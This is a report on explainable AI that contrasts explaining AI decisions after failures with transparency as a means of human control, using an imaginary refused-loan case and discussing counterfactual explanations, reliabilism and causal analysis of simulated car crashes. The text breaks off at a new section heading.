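# Explaining AI Decisions: After Failures, or for Human Control?

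## What is meant by explanation, transparency and control

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system gave one output rather than another. Banks, employers and parole boards use AI systems to sort people or to advise the staff who do, and many of those systems work in ways that nobody at these organisations can follow. Research on this problem is called explainable AI. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the military, started a programme under that name in 2016. According to the review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), the programme covered the design of explainable models and the psychology of what people need from an explanation.

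Writers disagree about when explanations of AI decisions matter. Some argue that people need them mainly after a system has erred or caused harm (the argument from failure). Others argue that people cannot direct, correct or stop a system if they cannot see how it works, so the information must exist before and during a decision as well as after it (the argument from control). Both sides use the words "explanation" and "transparency", but they often mean different things by them. The example of a refused loan illustrates the differences.

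### A refused loan

Suppose a woman earns £30,000 a year, owes £15,000 and applies for a loan. The bank runs her application through a model that a developer has trained on the records of past borrowers. The model puts her risk of default at 31%, the bank refuses anyone above 25%, and a clerk passes on the refusal. (She and her figures, here and below, are imaginary.)

If the model is a large neural network, the bank may be unable to explain why it produced the figure of 31%. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, point out that a modern model's internal state can consist of millions of interdependent variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a usable form. Even an engineer could print out every value and still not find a reason for the output. Here, a system is opaque when the people who use or oversee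 it cannot understand why it produced a particular output. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, borrows three sources of opacity from the researcher Jenna Burrell: the owner keeps the model secret, the reader lacks technical training, or the mathematics does not correspond to anything a human would recognise as a reason. A bank can address the first by publishing the model and the second by hiring experts, but neither step helps with the third.

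The bank could avoid the trouble by using an interpretable model, one simple enough to read. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, ran a contest using real applications for home equity credit. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry that placed first in the contest's empirical evaluation with only two rules, each with three conditions. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Such a model is itself the explanation of the refusal. The woman was refused because she met all three conditions of a rule, which anyone can check by hand. The conditions might be debt above 40% of income, a missed payment in the past year and a credit record shorter than five years.

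Making the model readable reduced accuracy only slightly there, but the data made this easier. Another response to the contest, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), notes that each of the 23 features in FICO's data has a plain meaning, and that most methods perform about equally well on data like this. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.8% accuracy for a readable model of the same type, the best result in its comparison. Photographs and free text don't come with ready-made features that have plain meanings.

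If the bank keeps its opaque model, someone can still explain its output afterwards. One common method lists the features that influenced the output. It starts from the average applicant's predicted risk, here 17%, and divides the difference between that and the woman's predicted risk, 31%, among the features: her debt adds 12 points, a missed payment adds 5, and a steady job subtracts 3. She learns that debt counted most, but not how much less debt would have been enough, because the 12 points may not shrink in proportion to the debt.

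A counterfactual explanation fills that gap. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. Such an explanation has the general form "the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v₁, v₂, …*; if they had had the values *v₁′, v₂′, …*, with everything else constant, it would have returned *p′*". Ideally, it gives the smallest change that produces the other result. For the woman, a member of staff could resubmit her application with the debt lowered step by step until the predicted risk reached 25%, perhaps at £9,000, and then tell her that the bank would have accepted her with £6,000 less debt. Staff can do this without inspecting the model's internals. Several counterfactuals can hold at once (less debt, or more income), and the smallest change may be useless to her if it concerns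 something she cannot alter. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual covers only what the output depends on, so it does not imply that debt causes default.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, describes what the methods have in common. On this account, an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input determined or influenced the output. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The woman would ask the third question if her neighbour, with the same income and debt, got the loan.

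### One decision and the whole system

Transparency is broader than explanation. It means that information is available about a system's purpose, data, tests and logs, as well as the reasons for its decisions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish explaining a decision, which means giving the reasons for that particular outcome, from explaining how to bake a cake, which need not refer to any particular cake. FICO asked its contestants for both "global" explanations of the model and "local" explanations of single predictions.

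A bank can supply either explanations or transparency without the other. It could publish where its training data came from, how often the model errs and how it tested for racial bias, and still be unable to tell the woman why she scored 31%. Or it could give every refused applicant a counterfactual and disclose nothing else. Lenders' reasons for the second policy include trade secrecy and the fear that applicants will game a model they understand. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* raises the question of whether FICO would want to release a readable model, or would do better with a "secret sauce". So explainability, which is the ability of a system or the people who run it to supply explanations, can be high where transparency is low.

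### Who the explanation is for

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should specify to whom. They sort the people around a system into six roles, and four recipients of explanations matter most for this report.

The developer wants to improve the model and needs both explanations and information about its internals. The overseer, who at the bank would be a loan officer, reviews outputs and may override them. This person wants to know whether to accept a given output. Tomsett and colleagues think explanations matter to overseers, but transparency about the internals matters little to those who make decisions without operating the system directly.

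The applicant is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation can help her understand the refusal, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change before she applies again. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* notes that US credit law already requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan. Her grounds to contest the refusal are useful only if the bank's procedures offer contestability, which means that a decision subject or an overseer can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it.

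Explaining a decision after a failure requires preparation before it, because an investigator, such as a regulator or an ombudsman, may arrive months later and have to reconstruct what happened. Tomsett and colleagues write that the system must therefore either have stored its decisions with their explanations or be able to generate the same explanations again. If the investigator wants to try altered applications, the model must also respond as it would have at the time, which takes more resources when developers keep updating it.

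### The argument from failure

Under this heading come three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that people ask for explanations mostly after failures. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that people often want an explanation when someone else's decision puzzles them or seems poor. If the claim is right, the bank should get letters asking for explanations from refused applicants and almost none from approved applicants. Researchers can test this claim about behaviour by watching people or asking them.

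Another is about obligation: decision-makers owe explanations mostly for harmful decisions. The case for it starts from cost. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but would also see fewer patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accordingly name three conditions under which society holds that a decision-maker owes an explanation:

- the decision affected somebody other than the person who made it;
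- knowing whether it was an error would be of some use, for instance in compensating the victim;
- there is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

An applicant who knows that the lender never checked her credit report satisfies the last condition. That condition is broader than the word "failure" suggests, because it also covers distrust of a decision-maker who has the power and the incentive to do harm. For that reason, company directors may have to explain themselves publicly and in advance, even when nothing seems wrong. The three conditions are also matters of degree, so less suspicion is required when the injury is serious. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, likewise ties the duty to explain to decisions that could cause harm, whoever or whatever makes them.

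The remaining claim is that explanations are most useful in diagnosis, when someone has to find out why a system erred and repair it. Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, described such work in a March 2026 interview in Help Net Security, *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* When a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, his team first asks whether the fault lies in the training or in the way the model runs. It then tries similar inputs to see whether the error is isolated, and checks whether the model's stated confidence can be trusted. It uses explanation methods only after that, to trace what drove the output. Debes thinks such errors often reveal more about a model than a thousand correct answers, but he says most teams log the error and move on.

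In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a refused applicant may be owed reasons that she never thinks to request, and an engineer may learn a great deal from an explanation that nobody was obliged to give.

### The argument from control

Claims of control, human oversight and meaningful human control differ greatly in strength. People control a system when they can direct, correct or stop it. Under human oversight, a person also monitors the system, as when a loan officer reviews its decisions and can overturn a refusal. Meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons, requires more. The system must respond to human reasons, and some person must be in a position to bear responsibility for what it does.

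One view is that the purpose of transparency is control. Robbins reads the demand for explicable AI chiefly as a demand for a way to accept or overrule an algorithm's output. If that is right, the loan officer is the person who most needs the reasons for refusing a loan, and she needs them while she can still change the decision. Cheon agrees that control is a purpose of transparency but not that it is the only one, arguing that decision-makers need explanations to exercise their own judgment and that decision subjects need them to have some basis for trusting the process.

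A stronger claim is that transparency is necessary for control. In *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI in Europe, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) warn of a "black box" mentality that treats AI systems as beyond human understanding "and hence control". They argue that people should keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate, and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To choose sensibly who should decide, they argue, people must know how the AI would act in their place.

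If the necessity claim means that control requires an explanation of each output, a single opaque system that people control would refute it. Cheon offers a possible example from medicine, a pill that has proved safe and effective although nobody knows how it works. People know when to use it and when to avoid it. But the trial results are information about the pill, so this is hardly a case of control without any transparency. Much of the dispute is about what kind of information people need in order to have control.

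The strongest claim is that transparency is sufficient for control, so that anyone who can see into a system can govern it. The article *Seeing without knowing* criticises the way recent writing about computer systems equates seeing with knowing and governing. At the bank, transparency would not be enough if the loan officer spotted a mistaken refusal but had no authority to reverse it. It would also not be enough if she had the authority and a clear explanation but approved the refusal anyway. Following a system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance.

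Some of these claims are compatible. People might seldom ask for explanations until something fails, and transparency might still be necessary for control, because people don't always ask for what control requires. The claims conflict over when explanations are owed. If a bank owes explanations only for decisions that someone already has reason to suspect, its loan officers will lack them for the rest, including the errors that nobody has noticed yet.

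### Both ideas in the early principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 entries. Number 7, "Failure Transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Number 8 requires an explanation that a competent human authority can audit whenever an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision. Number 16, "Human Control", holds that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems, but does not mention explanation. The list therefore includes both explanation and human control without connecting them. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected almost at once that the two transparency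 principles were "much too narrow", because many actions of advanced systems would be too complex and subtle for people to perceive.

Floridi and colleagues made the connection the following year. They compared six sets of principles, including Asilomar's, and concluded that AI needed a fifth principle in addition to the four traditional principles of bioethics. They called it explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). Alongside their argument about delegation, they recommend that individuals be able to obtain a clear explanation of a decision-making process, "especially in the event of unwanted consequences". The recommendation therefore gives priority to failures but also covers ordinary decisions.

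The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans, keeps this pairing. It repeats the failure principle and adds that it should also be possible to find out who is responsible. Its entry on human control now includes the capacity to understand and override AI systems, which the 2017 version left out.

Debes, speaking as a practitioner, was blunter about failure in the same interview. He said everything looks fine while the model is right, and "the liability surfaces only when something goes wrong", by which time the operator is explaining to a regulator or a court why it deployed something it could not explain. In his view, the liability already exists in many systems before anything goes wrong, wherever decisions about people or money rest on outputs that nobody involved can explain.

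## The case for explaining mainly what goes wrong

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century and are still not certain why it works. They relied on both drugs because patients got better. Defenders of opaque AI systems often start from cases like these. They argue that if a system gives correct results, people can rely on it without knowing how it reached them, and save explanation for when it errs.

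### Reliability without explanations

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People may rely on a result if it comes from a process that is reliable for the task.
2. People can establish by testing that a process is reliable, even when nobody knows how it works.
3. People may therefore rely on a well-tested opaque system without an explanation of each output.
4. No amount of testing rules out every error, and after an error an explanation helps people find the cause.
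5. People therefore need explanations mainly after errors.

The conclusion also depends on people noticing the errors, an assumption missing from the list. A patient whose headache persists knows that the aspirin failed, but an applicant wrongly refused by a bank may never find out that the decision was a mistake.

The claim about testing has good support in medicine. In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, points out that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. Randomised trials have convinced doctors that the drugs help, and Shah thinks judicious testing should be enough for AI models too. One of his examples is a model that predicts death within 24 hours, when it is too late for treatment and the clinician should call the family. For that purpose, it is enough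 to know that the model was right nine times out of the last ten. Shah worries that an explanation could even make clinicians needlessly distrust an accurate warning. For example, one model of hospital mortality relied on facts such as a visit from a priest, which predicts death well without causing it.

A plausible explanation can also be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials refuted this theory only after many women had undergone the more aggressive operation. In cases like this, a trial is better evidence than an explanation of why the treatment should work.

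But testing establishes reliability only for a particular use. One neural network, trained on hospital records, ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the records, because hospitals typically sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved them. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could safely go home would have endangered those patients. Defenders of reliability can reply that the network accurately predicted who dies under standard care, and that nobody had tested whether it could identify who needs care most. They would restrict each system to the uses it has been tested for. That is sensible, but someone has to realise that these are different questions. Further tests against the same hospital's records would not have exposed the danger, because the records confirmed the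 prediction.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the appeal to reliability into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, staff who use an AI system to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting a dose if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They state the idea as a comparison of probabilities:

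P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that was lucky before)

This inequality holds even if the two figures are 60% and 50%, so a hospital cannot use it alone to decide whether a system is good enough. It also needs evidence that the system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma take four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare results with known solutions and with experimental data;
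- robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

None of these four is an explanation, and Durán and Jongsma give a reason to doubt that explanations could replace them. Suppose a second program explains an opaque system by drawing a heat map over a medical image. A doctor who trusts the heat map needs some reason to think it represents what happened inside the first system. The second program may itself be opaque, and it may have ignored variables that mattered. Using a third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

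The objection does not apply to a model simple enough to read, since no second program is involved. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on such models would defeat the purpose of using AI. Rudin (2018) disagrees in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. FICO's contest results fit her view, but the question is harder for photographs.

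Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They introduce reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, but later suggest adding transparency to the indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their later *Response to our reviewers*, they say that one of their commentators' most prominent worries concerned the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

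They also note that reliability varies from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. This kind of problem is central to Grote's argument in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting, or may impair the decisions clinicians make with it.

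### Believing a result and acting on it

Doctors can believe a reliable result and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Out of concern for the baby's safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors can be justified in trusting a result without being justified in acting on it, and they want doctors and patients to deliberate about the choice.

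In that conversation, the parents need an account of the risks of each treatment, which a doctor can give without knowing how the algorithm works. Durán and Jongsma compare this with using an MRI scanner, which most doctors could not fully explain even though they are responsible for how they use it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They first reply that a justified belief may not be enough to justify acting on it. This gap matters more for a bank than for a hospital. A doctor who doubts a warning can order another test or wait, but at many banks the refusal follows automatically from the score, without anyone deliberating first.

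Shah draws a similar line. He wants the law to require causal explanations from automated systems that deny people job interviews, bail, loans, health care programmes or housing, so that people can make sure the decisions are fair. So his defence of unexplained models does not cover the woman the bank refused.

Tests can also detect some kinds of unfairness. Robbins mentions an algorithm that classifies moles as malignant or benign and does worse on dark skin, though it does not treat skin colour as a reason for a diagnosis. A hospital would discover the problem by comparing error rates across groups of patients, and might never discover it from explanations of single diagnoses, so testing is the better tool here. But a rejected applicant who has to decide whether to complain cannot learn from group error rates whether her own refusal depended on her race.

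### Robbins's objections to a general principle

Robbins raises three objections to the principle, common in lists of AI ethics principles, that AI as such must be explicable. Only some of them support the argument from failure.

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He asks his daughter why when she hits her brother, but he does not mind if she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why. Nobody would conclude that children in general must be explicable. Similarly, a refused loan needs an explanation whether a clerk or a neural network refused it. Robbins adds that once we specify which decisions need explaining, the principle of explicability no longer has anything to do with AI.

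Robbins is right that the decision triggers the duty to explain, but that duty still restricts who or what can make the decision. A bank that owes applicants reasons for its refusals must have a person or system that can give them before it refuses anyone. Robbins accepts this and concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require explanations. This is far stricter than a policy of using the system now and explaining it if something goes wrong.

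For low-risk uses, Robbins objects that a general principle would forbid useful systems for no good reason. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the world champion Ke Jie without explaining any of its moves, and nobody was harmed. When a bank's algorithm flags a card payment as fraudulent, the bank blocks the card until the customer confirms the payment, so the customer makes the final decision. Robbins also describes an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. He reports that it is 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster.

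The last example is a good test of whether people need explanations when they disagree with a machine. Suppose both accuracy figures come from the same 100 calls. The algorithm is wrong on 7 of them, so the operator can be right in at most 7 disagreements. If she is right in all 7, the algorithm is right in 27, because it gets 20 more calls right overall. Even in this case, the least favourable to the algorithm, it is right in 27 of 34 disagreements, or 79%. An operator who knows only the two track records will make fewer errors by following the algorithm whenever they disagree. An explanation would improve on this only if it helped her pick out the few disagreements in which she was right.

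Those few calls also cast doubt on Robbins's claim that the algorithm cannot cause harm. He reasons that if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he acknowledges the concern that operators may come to assume there is no arrest unless the algorithm detects one. An operator who follows it every time would miss arrests that she would have caught alone. The system could save more people overall even if some callers died who would have lived without it. Robbins concedes that it would be very difficult to establish that any algorithm carries no risk, and claims only that some uses carry little. OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?*, a university blog post sympathetic to his argument, adds that a low-stakes decision can later have consequences that someone has to account for.

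### The catch in explainable AI

Robbins's remaining objection is the most ambitious. He compares explainable AI to the rule in Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, under which a pilot can escape combat duty only if he is insane, but proves his sanity by asking. The argument goes:

1. If a decision requires an explanation, a person must be able to check that the considerations behind it are acceptable.
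2. To check them, the person must already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. Anyone who knows this can write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program.
4. Machine learning is therefore unnecessary for any decision that requires an explanation.

Robbins's own example suggests a problem. He imagines an explanation that a bank refused an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. Any loan officer can see that these are bad reasons without having a complete list of good ones. People often have this kind of partial knowledge. A teacher can tell that a pupil's handwriting is no reason to fail a physics exam, even if she can't list everything that makes an answer good. So a person can reject some explanations without knowing enough to write the program.

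Knowing which considerations are acceptable is also not enough to write a decision rule. The OsloMet post illustrates Robbins's point with a simple one: reject the loan if the ratio of debt to income exceeds 2, and otherwise accept it. A lender who knows that debt is relevant would still have to work out from past loans where to set the limit, and whether to lower it for someone with a missed payment. Machine learning can do this with considerations that people have approved in advance, and the result can be short enough to read, as FICO's contest showed. The argument leaves out this possibility by treating the choice as one between opaque learning and handwritten rules.

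Robbins considers reasons that nobody can yet classify. Suppose a diagnostic system relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors could not tell at once whether this was a good reason, but they could investigate, and if the link proved real they could add eye colour to an ordinary program. He thinks the explanation in this case adds to knowledge without justifying the particular diagnosis. That seems right, but it understates what the doctor gains, because an unfamiliar reason may be grounds for ordering another test for her current patient before anyone has done the research.

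The catch does show that explanations are of little use to an overseer who has no idea what makes a reason good or bad. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that explains each brushstroke of a modern painting. But most loan officers have some idea of what makes a good or bad reason for a loan decision.

Robbins also considers whether the purpose of the principle could be to diagnose failures. He agrees that after a self-driving car swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, an explanation would help prevent another crash. But he rejects this as the whole purpose, asking how anyone would know, when an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan, that something harmful had happened and that there was an explanation to demand. He argues instead that explicability serves human control of decisions. His question raises a serious difficulty for explaining only failures, because the people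 with the strongest claim to an explanation may not know they are entitled to it.

### Outputs that people can check

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts outputs by whether anyone can verify them. If an algorithm classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. In a game, the result shows whether a surprising move was good, as with AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which a human player had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Other outputs have no such test. If an algorithm is used to pick the best candidate for a job and the person hired does well, a rejected candidate might still have done better. Robbins calls such outputs "ideals" and discusses refused loans in the same group. He also counts generated text and images as unverifiable, because they succeed by serving a purpose, although people can and should check the facts in them.

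He then argues that explanations produced after the fact have no ethical value in any of these cases. If people can verify an output, they already have the control that an explanation might have given them. If they cannot, they would need to evaluate the reasons behind the output, which the available methods do not reliably supply. He compares such an explanation to a translation from a language that nobody else can read. The translation may be good, but no one can check it against the original. An explanation could also miss an unfair pattern, such as harmless-looking features that together stand in for race. Robbins accepts that explanations can suggest hypotheses for research, for instance about unknown signs of skin cancer. He advises avoiding opaque models wherever people require interpretability.

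The biopsy example is weaker than it looks. Doctors take biopsies of moles that the algorithm calls cancerous. If it calls a dangerous mole benign, the patient may go home without a biopsy, and nobody discovers the error until the cancer has spread. Similarly, a bank learns which approved applicants default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In both cases, the errors that people can check are the ones that do less harm to the patient or applicant. Whether anyone will verify an output therefore matters more than whether it can be verified in principle.

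The comparison with translation is also too strong for some explanations. If staff tell the woman that the bank would have accepted her with £6,000 less debt, they can test the claim by resubmitting her application with that change. Robbins mainly criticises methods that assign each feature a weight, and those have no such simple test. His worry about hidden stand-ins for race still applies, because staff can only test the changes they think of.

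The 2025 paper thus only partly supports the argument from failure. It agrees that explanations can help researchers learn, which includes learning from mistakes. But if explanations of opaque models have no ethical value, they have none for the victim of an error, and a bank could not meet its duty to her by giving her one afterwards.

### Whether AI faces a higher standard than people

Another argument for waiting until something goes wrong is that people treat one another this way. Durán and Jongsma remark that we generally accept human decision-makers' explanations after the event as sufficient. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decision-making to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They review evidence that much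 human decision-making has transparency problems too, although they agree that transparency and explainability matter.

Psychological research offers one reason for the overestimate. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues noticed that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The researchers think people object more to unexplained decisions by algorithms than by humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

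In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out and rejects an argument by Zerilli and colleagues. Its first premise is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. Its second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Whether a clerk is more transparent than a model depends on how one measures transparency. A clerk can answer questions about a refusal, but may sincerely give a reason that played no part in it. A bank can run its model on a thousand altered versions of the same application and see which changes affect the decision, which it could not do with a clerk. However, an applicant can often guess what the clerk had in mind because they share a great deal of experience, and she has no such basis for guessing about a neural network.

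The other premise is doubtful even if people and machines are equally opaque. Perhaps both should meet a higher standard. A flaw in a bank's model can also affect every applicant, not just those who reach one biased clerk's desk. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard and identifies two kinds of situations in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

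Treating AI and people equally could require explanations even when nothing has gone wrong. If a bank required its clerks to give written reasons for every refusal, it would have to require them from its software too. The comparison with people is strongest as an argument against requiring AI to explain everything.

### What it takes to diagnose a failure

Finding out what went wrong requires records. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The device would continuously record sensor data and relevant data about the robot's internal state. (The name refers to an aircraft's black box, not to a black-box model, which is opaque.) They argued that investigators would need such a record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident and who was responsible.

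A recording shows what happened, but an investigator still has to work out which of the recorded facts mattered. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) offer a method for this in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. They point out that people analyse failures for two purposes. Sometimes engineers want to make the failure happen again, for instance because it is rare and they need more examples to study. At other times they want to know what would have prevented it, and answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

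Their main example is a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with numbered obstacles. The method treats the network as a black box. An analyst removes some of the obstacles, runs the simulation again, and sees whether the car still crashes in the same way. Two definitions follow:

- A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when every other obstacle is gone.
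- A necessary explanation is a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash.

"Minimal" means no smaller part of the set would have the same effect. In one scene, the car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, even though these two obstacles alone would not cause it.

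To measure how much each factor contributed, Yaacov and colleagues use a quantity called the degree of responsibility. It equals

1/(1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on it, the degree is 0. In the scene with the car:

- For obstacle 3, the analyst must first remove obstacle 1. The car still crashes, but now removing obstacle 3 prevents the crash. So *k* = 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2.
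- For obstacle 1, the same reasoning with the numbers swapped also gives 1/2.
- For obstacle 6, no other change is needed, because the car cannot hit an obstacle that is not there. So *k* = 0 and the degree is 1.

Yaacov and colleagues define the quantity as one divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the factor. This gives the same result here, since obstacles 1 and 3 form a set of two. They regard the answer for obstacle 6 as correct but uninteresting, and in their experiments they do not let the method remove the obstacle that the car hits.

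The measure also works for a loan. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has high debt, a missed payment or a short credit record, and the woman has all three. Correcting her debt gets her the loan only if she also corrects the other two, so *k* = 2 and her debt has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If the bank instead refuses only people who have all three, correcting any one of them would get her the loan, so each has a degree of 1. The degrees then add up to 3, so they are not shares of a total, and despite the name they don't measure moral blame.

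Calculating these values exactly is impractical when there are many obstacles, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each one. The method therefore tries a sample of random removals, uses the results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, and removes obstacles in order of estimated responsibility until the crash disappears. It then discards any unnecessary removals. Yaacov and colleagues tested it in two driving simulators, on scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. It used fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the reduction varied widely, from 442 runs to 161 on one short, narrow track with 15 obstacles, and from 340 to 324 on a curved track with 19 obstacles in the other simulator.

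They also used necessary explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car would not crash. With 400 runs, their method found one at least as often as random search and an earlier method called DeCaF, and its scenes were closer to the original in almost every setting. In the simpler simulator, random search also succeeded every time, so the advantage of their method there was that it found smaller changes.

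These results support the claim that people can diagnose an opaque system's failures without reading its internals, but they come from simulations in which the analyst knows the position of every obstacle and can repeat the drive at will. After a real crash, an investigator would need a recording detailed enough to rebuild the scene and a working copy of the driving software. The analysis identifies obstacles that someone could have moved, but it does not explain why the neural network steered badly around them, which an engineer would want to know to repair the network.

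The method also needs a test that separates failures from successes before it can begin. For the car this is easy, because it either reaches the end of the track or hits something. For a refused loan, someone would first have to establish that the refusal was a mistake.

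## The case for transparency as a means of human control

Suppose £6,000 of the woman's recorded £15,000 debt is an old loan she has already repaid. With the correct figure of £9,000, the model would have put her risk of default at 25% and the bank would have accepted her. Instead she gets a refusal letter. She does not know which figure the bank used, and the clerk sees only a score of 31%, so neither has any reason to ask for an explanation.

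Cases like this motivate Robbins's question about wrongly refused loans. If people get explanations only after known failures, she would get hers too late or not at all.

Someone who favours explaining only failures could reply that the bank should look harder for them. It could lend to 100 refused applicants chosen at random and count how many repay. That would show whether the model overstates the risk for refused applicants as a group, but it would not uncover the repaid loan in this woman's file. Even if she were in the sample and repaid, that would not prove the refusal was a mistake, because 69 out of 100 people with a true risk of 31% repay. The bank could also compare a sample of files with outside records, but this would reveal such errors only in the files it checked. Telling each applicant which debt figure the model used would be a better safeguard, because the applicant is most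 likely to notice if it is wrong.

### What an explanation lets a person do

As Robbins reads it, explicability serves control by letting a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision, and so bear moral responsibility for it. (He does not claim that this is the only kind of control.)

This purpose limits what counts as a good explanation. Robbins thinks people want the considerations that contributed to the particular decision, so that they can judge whether it was justified. A technical account of how AlphaGo updates its estimates and picks a move does not show what was good about the move. A good track record does not explain a decision either. If the best heart surgeon in the world left a sponge inside a patient, a nurse who asked why would not be satisfied to hear how good the surgeon is.

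The sponge example suits Robbins because the nurse can already see that something is wrong. When nobody can see an error, the surgeon's record may be the best evidence available, as defenders of reliability argue. But they cannot give that answer to his other example, in which an algorithm labels someone a dangerous criminal because of his race, and he is in fact dangerous. A test of accuracy would count the label as a success, but a judge who knew the reason should reject it. Counting such cases as failures would mean counting bad reasons as failures too, and people would then need to see the reasons to know that a failure had occurred.

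Robbins also argues that an explanation meant to secure control should go to the person using the algorithm. A heat map of a brain scan may help a doctor but mean nothing to the patient. Similarly, an applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her may not know whether it was high enough to justify a refusal. That is often true, but the woman with the repaid loan knows she repaid it, and the loan officer does not. The officer cannot overrule the refusal because of the wrong debt figure until someone points out the error. Robbins accepts that applicants should sometimes get explanations for other ethical purposes, such as contesting incorrect decisions. In the woman's case, contesting the decision would also give the officer control over it.

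### Tracking and tracing

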